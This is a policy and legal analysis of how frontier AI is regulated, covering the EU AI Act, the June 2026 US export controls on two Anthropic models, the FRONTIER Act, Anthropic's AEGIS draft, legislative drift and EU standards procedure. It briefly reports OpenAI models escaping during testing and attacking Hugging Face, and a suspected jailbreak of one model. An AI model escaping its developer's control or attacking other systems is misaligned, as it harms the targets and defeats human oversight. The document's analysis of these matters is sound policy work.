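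### Designation in the European Union

The European Commission can classify a model without going to court first. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold of 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the duty can begin before training has finished.

The company can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission, but it must show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds too little support for the company's arguments, it rejects them and the model is classified as having systemic risk.

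The Commission must justify designating a model below the threshold. When the scientific panel sends an alert, it must give the facts and reasons behind its suspicion. The panel cannot designate a model itself, and the Commission may decide not to act on the alert. A company that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons.

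The company can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts. Judges interpret the Act's words for themselves, but usually overturn a complex technical assessment only if they find a manifest error. The company would therefore do better to dispute which models count as the "most advanced" than to dispute what a benchmark shows about its own model.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also request changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market. The Commission can request measures to reduce risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The test for withdrawal is worded more loosely, although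 withdrawal is more drastic, and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality would still require the Commission to consider milder measures first.

The Commission's power over models that a company has not yet placed on the market is less clear. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. A company could infer that it has no duties for a model that only its own staff use. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use.

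The choice between these readings matters most when a model escapes during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July. On the narrow reading, the Commission would have no power over how the developer handles an unreleased model. On the broad reading, a developer that intends to sell the model in Europe must already manage the dangers of building it. The broad reading gives the word "development" some effect and fits a notification duty that can begin during training. It is harder to apply to a model the company never intends to sell, because the Act places these duties on companies that put models on the market.

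### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* attributes this to the risk of breaking the order by accident.

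The letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence the general rules would not require. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies two legal bases: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. Neither contains a capability threshold for AI models. The government named two models and did not have to show that they had reached any defined level.

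Accounts of the government's reasons differ in emphasis. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) cites Reuters, which obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) says the government believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards, and adds that the letter gave no details of the method. The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak. But without details, outsiders could not judge how serious the weakness was.

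Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the order an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities". The government had not published the order at that point. The Harvard Law Review later described it as a secret letter, issued without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide.

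The order also depended on what counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether an AI company has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The model stays on the company's computers, and only text crosses the border. Commerce treated access as something it could control, and its interpretation took effect at once because Anthropic complied.

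Anthropic could also have disputed the legal basis. The 2018 act requires the government to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes public notice and comment, so a company could question whether the government had identified its models that way. But Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the ordinary court review of agency action. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but that is harder to win than a claim that an official misread a statute.

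Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access the next day. The withdrawal did not settle whether the government had interpreted "export" correctly.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that officials had to improvise with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and were possibly open to legal challenge, and that the company had no due process. He takes no position on whether the order was wise. The Cato Institute argues more broadly that AI companies have accepted more and more duties, while no statute limits when the government may act against them, requires it to publish its reasons or sets a threshold it must meet. A president could therefore punish a company whose product he considered "too woke"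 and call the product dangerous.

Officials' statements give this worry some basis. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House AI task force, expects the government to use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Whether a company cooperates is not necessarily related to what its model can do. Anthropic was also on poor terms with the administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February. This doesn't show that Lutnick acted for political reasons, but without a threshold or published findings, outsiders have little to check his stated reasons against.

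### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill adopts California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. For weapons, it replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with any "assistance that is not publicly available", which is a lower threshold because even elementary help might not be public.

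The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves open whether the risk or the catastrophe has to be near. Read literally, the definition covers a model that could help someone build a weapon at any time in the next two years, because the risk already exists, and "imminent" adds almost nothing. If the catastrophe has to be near, the Secretary would usually need evidence of a particular plot or of a model already out of control. The bill expressly directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set criteria for some other terms, such as "substantial modification" of a model, but not for this one. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would therefore choose between the readings without having to defer to the Secretary's.

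A judge might not get that chance for weeks. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, but may skip this if the risk is too imminent. The company has until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order requires a written finding of facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

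Until Commerce issues a final order, the company can bring only constitutional claims. Commerce could have carried out the entire June halt under a provisional order, without any judge reviewing whether the risk was imminent. But it would have had to state a preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. Once Commerce issues a final order, a federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or contrary to law.

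The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for judging this kind of risk. If the Secretary has published methods, Commerce must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order. Otherwise, Commerce can make the finding without that assessment, which gives the Secretary more discretion, but companies would know less about the threshold. Congress could prevent this by requiring the department to publish methods by a fixed date.

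Supporters of a federal statute point to the June order. Bullock, writing about a predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that such a law would deal with national security risks transparently, on a sound legal basis and with democratic legitimacy. He complained that the predecessor did not make clear what would happen if a developer's safeguards were inadequate. An emergency power is one answer, and the case for letting the Secretary act before a court does is that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so even a few weeks of argument could be too long.

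The FRONTIER Act also responds to Cato's complaint by limiting the executive. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the limit applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Lutnick's reported reason in June was misuse by foreign military intelligence, which need not involve 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A future Secretary could cite the same reason and argue that the emergency procedure did not apply.

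The unclear definition would therefore affect both the power and its limit. A developer fighting an emergency order would want "imminent catastrophic risk" read narrowly. If it were fighting an export control, it would want the phrase read broadly, so it could argue that the government should have used the emergency procedure.

### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, AEGIS, in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same two figures, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to issue the order.

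| | Export controls of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Capability or harm threshold | None | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the two figures, from one of three sources |
| Hearing before the halt | No formal hearing | Normally, unless the risk is too imminent | Before a judge, who can act without notice in an emergency |
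| Ordinary court review | Mostly excluded by statute | Only after a final order | Built in, since a judge makes the order |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, although the company, as the target of the June order, had obvious reasons to want a judge involved. Bullock considered the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and acknowledged that weaker shutdown powers might make sense to someone who did not trust the executive to use them responsibly.

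In posts collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft set "an absurdly high bar". He wrote that a finding of imminent catastrophe would not be enough, because the head of the agency would also have to show in detail, without deference from the court, that no alternative could prevent it. The judge would then have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer and others, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin also feared that the draft would prevent state courts from stopping dangerous models, which could make a halt harder to obtain than under existing law.

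Calvin's complaint about the balance of harms is a little overstated, because a judge who reached that stage would already have found that a catastrophe was imminent. The requirement to rule out every alternative is a stronger reason to think that Commerce would rarely win. A developer can nearly always propose another safeguard, and Commerce would have to prove that the safeguard would fail. Calvin's point about existing law is also supported by thezvi's report that eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the draft to make the states' role clearer, and accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

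Cimino also described the aim as blocking a model that has "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", which is a different threshold from the one in the draft. A model could meet this description for months while nobody was known to be planning an attack, and a judge might then find that no catastrophe was imminent. If Anthropic wants the power to cover such a model, the draft should refer to capabilities and safeguards directly.

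Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected to the two figures, saying that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people and that harms such as AI-powered fraud were left out. Cimino answered that the figures came from California law and would not restrict the government's other tools or a company's liability. But California uses them to determine which risks a developer must assess and describe, whereas AEGIS uses them to determine when a judge may stop a model. A high figure lets a company in California write less about smaller dangers, but under AEGIS it allows a model that might kill 40 people to stay in use unless the government has another power to stop it.

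For the blocking power, the draft refers to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so the harm need not have occurred yet. Critics sometimes assume that it must have. thezvi argues that an incident such as the Hugging Face breach would trigger nothing without harm on that scale, which is not quite right for this power. Commerce could use a breach that hurt nobody as evidence of what might happen next, but it would struggle to persuade a judge that something so much worse was imminent.

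It is also unclear whether AEGIS would have prevented the June order. CNA, citing Politico, reported that the draft explicitly bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Cimino said that it does not replace export controls. Both can be true, because Commerce administers export controls and the bar applies to other agencies. But if Commerce kept that power, a Secretary who wanted to halt a model could write another letter, which would be much easier than proving an imminent catastrophe to a judge.

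None of these proposals had become law when CNA reported on the draft in October, and Congress was out of session until after the November elections. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described AEGIS as an early, private draft. Semafor thought only a third bill, from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had a chance of passing before 2027. But Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a Punchbowl report that the bill had been delayed by disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

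## What a later majority can do with the wording

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act or one of its rivals, a later Congress can change it. Critics of loose definitions argue that vague wording makes this easier, because a new majority could make "material risk" or "significantly helps" meaningless without repealing anything. Political scientists have studied this concern, which they call drift, since the 1980s. Their work suggests that vague wording mostly gives power to the officials and judges who interpret a law, and less to the next legislative majority.

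### Two kinds of drift

Bureaucratic drift happens when an agency carries out a law differently from the way its authors intended. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why drift is hard to reverse. A federal law is normally a compromise among the House, the Senate and the President, who want different things. When the agency departs from that compromise, it often moves closer to what one of them originally wanted, and that one will not help to restore the deal.

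Suppose a law lets an agency decide how much uplift counts as "significant". The House wants duties to begin when a model raises novices' success by 20 percent, the Senate prefers 50 percent and the President 100 percent. They pass the law on the understanding that the agency will choose 60, but it chooses 90. The House and Senate want to return to 60, but the President vetoes the change because 90 is closer to the figure he prefers. (This example leaves out the possibility that Congress overrides him.) If the agency had chosen 30, the House would have blocked a return to 60, because 30 is closer to its preferred 20.

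All three will agree to act only if the agency picks a figure below 20 or above 100, and even then they may not restore the original bargain. If the agency picks 130, which is 30 points from the President's ideal, he will accept a new figure of 70 or more but not the original 60. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that a coalition cannot rely on the threat of new legislation and has to constrain the agency in advance. They acknowledge that repeated dealings between agencies and politicians complicate the results.

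Courts can cause the same problem without a later majority. After Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, federal judges made it stricter by holding that the government had to prevent "significant deterioration" of air that was already clean. They relied on a loosely worded statement that the Act was meant to "protect and enhance" air quality. According to McCubbins and colleagues, legislators had probably not expected this, and the original bargain was lost because too many politicians preferred the new policy. In 1977 Congress made the Environmental Protection Agency keep fuller written records and explain its intentions more clearly.

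Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described the other danger, coalitional drift, in 1989. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) summarises their point that a coalition can lose the next election and its successors can then overturn the law. The successors can also, perhaps more easily, use hearings and budgets to make agencies apply the law differently. Such pressure can change what the law means in practice without the visible change to its text that overturning it would bring. Critics of vague wording have this kind of change in mind.

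The prospect of either change makes a law worth less to its supporters today. Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, observes that legislators often receive their side of a political deal before their constituents do, so the constituents want some assurance that the next legislature will not cancel it. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, describes this as a problem of credibility. Nobody can enforce a politician's promise in court, so politicians who are free to change their minds find it hard to make deals and look for ways to commit themselves. An AI developer has a similar doubt when it considers spending heavily on safeguards that the law will require in three years, and it has a reason to wait if it expects repeal.

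Protecting against one kind of drift can worsen the other. An independent board is harder for a new majority to redirect, but the coalition that created it also loses control over it. Legislators seem willing to accept this loss when they are unsure of keeping power. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) cites research by Craig Volden that found states used insulated boards more when their legislators faced greater political uncertainty.

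### Why a coalition accepts vague words

McCubbins and colleagues recommend precise wording whenever a coalition can state the outcome it wants. They add that this does not work if the best policy depends on specialised information or knowledge of the problem changes often. Both conditions hold for dangerous AI capabilities. A legislator who wrote a precise uplift threshold in 2023 would have been guessing at what models could do and how anyone would test them. Gersen reports that in formal models of delegation, the more an agency knows about a policy's likely effects compared with politicians, the more discretion politicians want to give it, as long as it broadly shares their aims.

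A vague definition can also attract more votes than a precise one. In a chamber of 100 legislators, 40 might want duties to begin at any measurable uplift, 35 might want them to begin only when a model doubles novices' success, and 25 might oppose the law altogether. If each of the first two groups prefers no law to the other's threshold, neither precise version can pass. A bill that refers to "significant" uplift could get 75 votes, because both groups can hope that the agency or the courts will later agree with them.

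Whoever interprets the word then has to settle the disagreement. Each side spends money trying to persuade the agency, and McCubbins and colleagues point out that this leaves the coalition worse off. Its members might still accept that cost to get a law passed. California's SB 53 left developers to define their own capability thresholds, so legislators who disagreed about the right level could vote for the same bill.

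### The routes open to a new majority

A later majority that dislikes a rule has four ways to weaken it:

- amend or repeal the text;
- delay the date on which the duties begin;
- pre-empt it, which means overriding it with a law from a higher level of government;
- leave the text alone and change who interprets it, or what those people have the money and instructions to do.

A vague definition is about as easy to amend, delay or pre-empt as a precise one. A legislature can raise a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations as easily as it can delete the word "material". At most, vague wording makes it easier for the majority to present weakening the rule as clarifying it.

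Vagueness matters much more when a new official interprets the law. Suppose California elects an Attorney General who thinks SB 53 burdens the AI industry. He could decide that a risk is "material" only if there is evidence of an actual plot, and bring no case without it. He could not plausibly read the law's training threshold of 10^26 operations as 10^27. But he could also decline to bring any cases, even under a precise statute. Precise wording is more effective against an official who wants to stretch the law, because a developer facing a penalty can ask a judge to enforce the exact words.

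Gersen mentions two federal examples. The Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it had authority to regulate tobacco, then claimed that authority under the same statute, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it could not regulate greenhouse gases, and the Court rejected that position in 2007. An executive can thus use the same text to justify more regulation or less, although judges may disagree, and since *Loper Bright* they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading.

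The critics' argument is strongest when a new majority controls only part of the government. In the earlier example, a President who wants a threshold of 100 percent cannot persuade Congress to write it into the law, but he may be able to appoint an official who reads "significant" that way. McCubbins and colleagues note that the President can dismiss the heads of agencies and issue executive orders without either chamber's agreement, although the Senate normally has to confirm a new head. A party that controls the presidency and both chambers needs vague wording less because it can amend the statute, though a quiet change of interpretation may attract less opposition than a public vote.

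### New York's amendments and the European delay

Precise wording did not stop New York from changing its RAISE Act. In March 2026 the state removed the $100 million minimum for training costs and the coverage of distilled models, as Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. These provisions were among the clearest in the Act, since an accountant could have applied the first and the second included a dollar figure.

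New York is also a poor example of a *later* majority, because the governor who signed the original act had already negotiated the changes to it. She belonged to the enacting coalition, as McCubbins and colleagues use the term, and her veto gave her the same kind of bargaining power as the President has in their model.

The amendments weakened the act in some respects but extended it in others. A company with annual revenue of $600 million might spend $80 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The original act would not have covered that model because it cost too little, but the amended act requires the company to have a safety framework. Another company, with revenue of only $200 million, might spend $150 million on an equally large training run. That company would have had the full duties under the original act but is exempt from most of them under the amended one. The clearest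 loss of coverage is for distilled models, because they can fall far below the compute threshold.

The European Union is a better test, because voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024, three months after the old one approved the AI Act. On 16 June 2026 the new Parliament approved a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the package entered into force on 27 July.

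Its most important change was to the dates. Rules on stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The new majority changed the original dates even though they were clear.

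These rules concern particular uses of AI and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. None of the amendments Matheson lists changes "high-impact capabilities" or the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Omnibus is therefore evidence of what a later majority can do to a precise deadline, but it provides little evidence of how one would treat a vague threshold for dangerous capabilities.

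Parliament did rewrite some unclear terms elsewhere in the Act. Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This wording is clearer and also narrower. It is meant to exclude features that only assist users or improve performance, as long as their failure would not endanger health or safety. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would still count, while software that shortens waiting times normally would not.

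The change to the AI literacy duty is harder to defend as a clarification. Companies previously had to "ensure" a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to "support the development" of it. Both versions are vague, but Parliament weakened the duty, because a company can now comply without achieving any particular result. Uncertainty over what level was "sufficient" may have made the change easier to justify, but Parliament could have made it anyway.

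The majority also used the Omnibus to add restrictions, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and giving the EU AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems. Opponents of a law cannot be sure that reopening it will produce only the changes they want.

### Pre-emption by Congress

A federal law can override a state's rule however carefully the state drafted it. If Congress prohibited states from regulating frontier models, California could enforce neither its precise threshold of 10^26 operations nor its vague reference to "material risk". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later proposals combined limits on the states with a federal law on frontier models, but none had passed by October 2026.

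The wording of the federal law matters because a vague pre-emption clause can leave it unclear how much state law survives. Suppose Congress provided that "no state may enforce a law relating to the safety of frontier models". This would clearly displace SB 53's duty to have a safety framework, but it might or might not displace a consumer protection law that state attorneys general invoke after a model attacks another company. Courts have struggled for decades with similar wording in the federal law on employee benefits, which overrides state laws that "relate to" benefit plans. In 1995 the Supreme Court observed that if it read those words as broadly as possible, pre-emption would have almost no limit.

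A precise definition in the federal law would still leave open whether states could regulate smaller models, unless the law addressed those models directly. Maldonado reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, used California's definition of a frontier model. Under such a law, a state might regulate models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which fall below the definition's threshold. The state's lawyers would argue that Congress had not dealt with those models, while developers would argue that Congress had chosen to leave them unregulated.

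People have already argued over whether state courts could still stop dangerous models under Anthropic's AEGIS draft. A majority that wanted to weaken state regulation without admitting it would have good reason to leave a clause on this point unclear, since judges would then decide how far it reached.

### A request to make SB 53 stricter

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI probably did not have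 to report the attack under the law's existing definitions.

OpenAI's position shows that a company can push to reopen a rule because it wants the rule to be stricter. The company asked for new duties rather than new definitions, so an amendment based on its request could leave "catastrophic risk" as vague as before. The amendment would still make the law more useful, because a monitoring duty applies whether or not anyone can show that a particular incident increased that risk.

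Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway. Established companies can pay for monitoring staff and technology more easily than new ones can. In 2025, OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom that small companies often could not absorb compliance costs. For now, SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million limits this effect, since most start-ups fall below it. Kimura's objection would be stronger if legislators lowered that threshold or applied the new duties to every frontier developer.

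OpenAI made the request in a post published about ten days before the California legislature's regular session ended on 31 August, which left very little time to amend the statute before 2027.

### Thresholds that change without a vote

A precise threshold can also come to cover many more models even when no majority wants to change it. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 became the first model to cross 10^26 operations in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule for a few exceptional models would then apply to an ordinary class of products, with no change to its text.

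This projection counts models, not companies. California, New York and Illinois impose their main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so the number of firms that need a safety framework may grow much more slowly than the number of models. As training methods improve, models below the threshold could also become more capable, so a fixed threshold could eventually cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

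The EU's comparison with the "most advanced" models is less exposed to this problem because its meaning changes with the technology. A legislature worried about drift therefore has to weigh the freedom that vague wording gives future officials against the risk that technical progress will change the effect of a fixed number without anyone having chosen the result.

Such a change may be hard to reverse, for the reason McCubbins and colleagues give. Some legislators will like the wider coverage, some companies will have adapted to it, and either group may be able to block a new number. A later majority that prefers the wider coverage can keep it by doing nothing.

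### Ways to control later change

One remedy is to let officials update the number. Article 51 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. It does this through a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, made up of member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, or 361 out of 720, which is fewer than the 423 who supported the Omnibus.

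This procedure is fast because nobody has to assemble a majority for the new number, but it also makes the rule less stable. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer be presumed to present systemic risk, even if no member of Parliament had voted for the change. The Commission could still designate that model individually, but it would have to justify doing so. A precise threshold does little to keep the rule stable when an executive body can change the number.

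California accepted slower updates in exchange for more stable definitions. Its Department of Technology reviews the statute's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. If the department recommended a new threshold in January 2027, legislators could pass a bill that year, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. Suppose developers halved the compute needed for a given capability in the meantime. A model equivalent to one that had needed 10^26 operations would then need only 5 × 10^25, and the new threshold would be out of date when it took effect. The delay does give companies time to prepare and lets the public see who proposed the change.

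A Senate proposal would go further by requiring Congress to approve any new definition before it takes effect, though an agency could use its technical knowledge to draft one. This requirement protects the original bargain against an agency that wants to rewrite it. It also brings back the difficulty in the uplift example, because a single chamber that preferred the old definition could keep it in place indefinitely. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 sets the opposite default for ordinary federal regulations, which take effect unless Congress passes a resolution to reject them. That default would be more practical for a threshold that may need frequent updates.

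Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to consult industry, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. This would keep the rule closer to its purpose than a compute threshold would. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, so each new administration could influence the definition. The center would also depend on developers for much of its information. McCubbins and colleagues warn that an agency without the resources to produce its own evidence relies more on well-organised interests. A legislature that adopted Maldonado's plan would also need to fund independent testing.

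Procedural rules can help, though their effects are uncertain. McCubbins and colleagues argue that public notice and hearings warn politicians before an agency departs from the deal they made, and that legislators can design these procedures to favour the groups the law is supposed to benefit. Gersen describes evidence against the second claim. During a reform of American health care payments, the agency responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to help. Consultations on AI thresholds could likewise favour developers over the law's intended beneficiaries if developers submit most of the technical evidence.

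A slow procedure also gives a new majority time to take power, so a coalition that fears losing the next election may prefer a deadline. MacDonald and McGrath studied federal statutes from 1995 to 2014 and rulemaking from 1997 to 2014, and found that Congress set more deadlines when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and faster still when they had a deadline. If the FRONTIER Act required Commerce to publish its methods for judging "imminent catastrophic risk" within a year, its sponsors could probably influence those methods while still in power. But good tests for dangerous capabilities may not exist within a year, and Gersen notes that an unreasonable deadline can lead to a poor decision that a court or legislature later overturns.

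A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless legislators renew it. This forces them to reconsider a definition that technology may have made outdated, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, listing some of them by name. The precision of the list did not prevent the ban from lapsing in 2004, when Congress failed to renew it. A sunset clause in an AI statute would give developers a reason to postpone expensive safeguards as the expiry date approached. Legislators could reduce this risk by making only the compute threshold expire and naming an official to set a new one if they failed to agree.

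## How a standards committee settles a disputed definition

Legislators who don't want to set a threshold themselves, or trust a single official to do it, can leave the details to a standards committee. In the European Union, companies that follow a harmonised standard get a "presumption of conformity" with the law. The committee's unelected members try to agree on a text before anyone votes on it, so how the committee handles a word like "significantly" depends partly on what counts as agreement.

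### What counts as consensus

ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with an interest in the matter. The definition also requires the committee to try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity.

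Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two bodies' rules of procedure, opposition is sustained if an important part of the concerned interests expresses it in minuted meetings and maintains it, and if it is incompatible with the position the committee has otherwise reached. The committee's leaders decide case by case whether an objection meets this test. If it doesn't, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but they don't have to succeed. The Directives state explicitly that sustained opposition is not a veto, although the objectors can appeal.

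The number of objectors matters less than whom they represent. Suppose 30 experts are defining "novice" and five of them object at every meeting. If all five work for the same cloud company, the leaders could reasonably treat them as one voice within the industry and move on. The leaders would find it much harder to deny that an important part of the concerned interests is opposed if the five were the only consumer representatives.

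The phrase "important part" also has borderline cases, and the people who apply it are responsible for finishing the document. A chair facing a deadline has a reason to decide that an objection is minor or comes from too narrow a group.

### From request to legal effect

The main European example is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC that is writing standards for the AI Act. The European Commission has asked it only for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. None of these standards sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models, but the committee's work is the best available evidence of how a European committee would handle one. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg's guide (2023, updated 2025) divides the procedure into six steps.

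| Step | Who decides | What can happen to a disputed term |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, with the approval of member states' representatives | The Commission lists the topics to cover, and CEN and CENELEC may refuse the request |
| Drafting | Technical experts in a working group | The experts seek unanimity, or consensus if that fails |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies, which vote and comment | The experts may change the term, keep it or remove it |
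| Formal vote | National standards bodies | They accept or reject the whole text, with only minor edits |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | The text becomes a voluntary standard |
| Citation | The Commission | If the Commission approves the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, following it brings a presumption of conformity |

National bodies therefore vote twice in the ordinary procedure, and "consensus" describes the drafting better than the whole process. Under recent editions of the CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations, a standard passes if, not counting abstentions, at least 55 percent of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65 percent of the combined population of the countries voting. The Council of the EU uses the same two percentages for most of its decisions.

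The population condition gives large countries considerable power. CEN has 34 national members, representing countries with about 630 million people. If all of them voted, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, with about 260 million, could defeat a standard that the other 30 supported. A small country lacks this protection, and although its experts may have objected throughout the drafting, nobody considers whether its opposition is sustained once voting starts.

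The experts and the national bodies also have different loyalties. A code of conduct requires the experts to work for the "net benefit of the European community", even against their employer's wishes. A national body decides its vote in a committee of companies, public authorities and civil society groups from its own country, and these participants typically pay a fee to take part.

The European Commission has a large role at the start and end of the procedure and a smaller one in between. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it described standardisation as a private activity and said it could not interfere with a standard's technical content. But seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard.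 After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard does not satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

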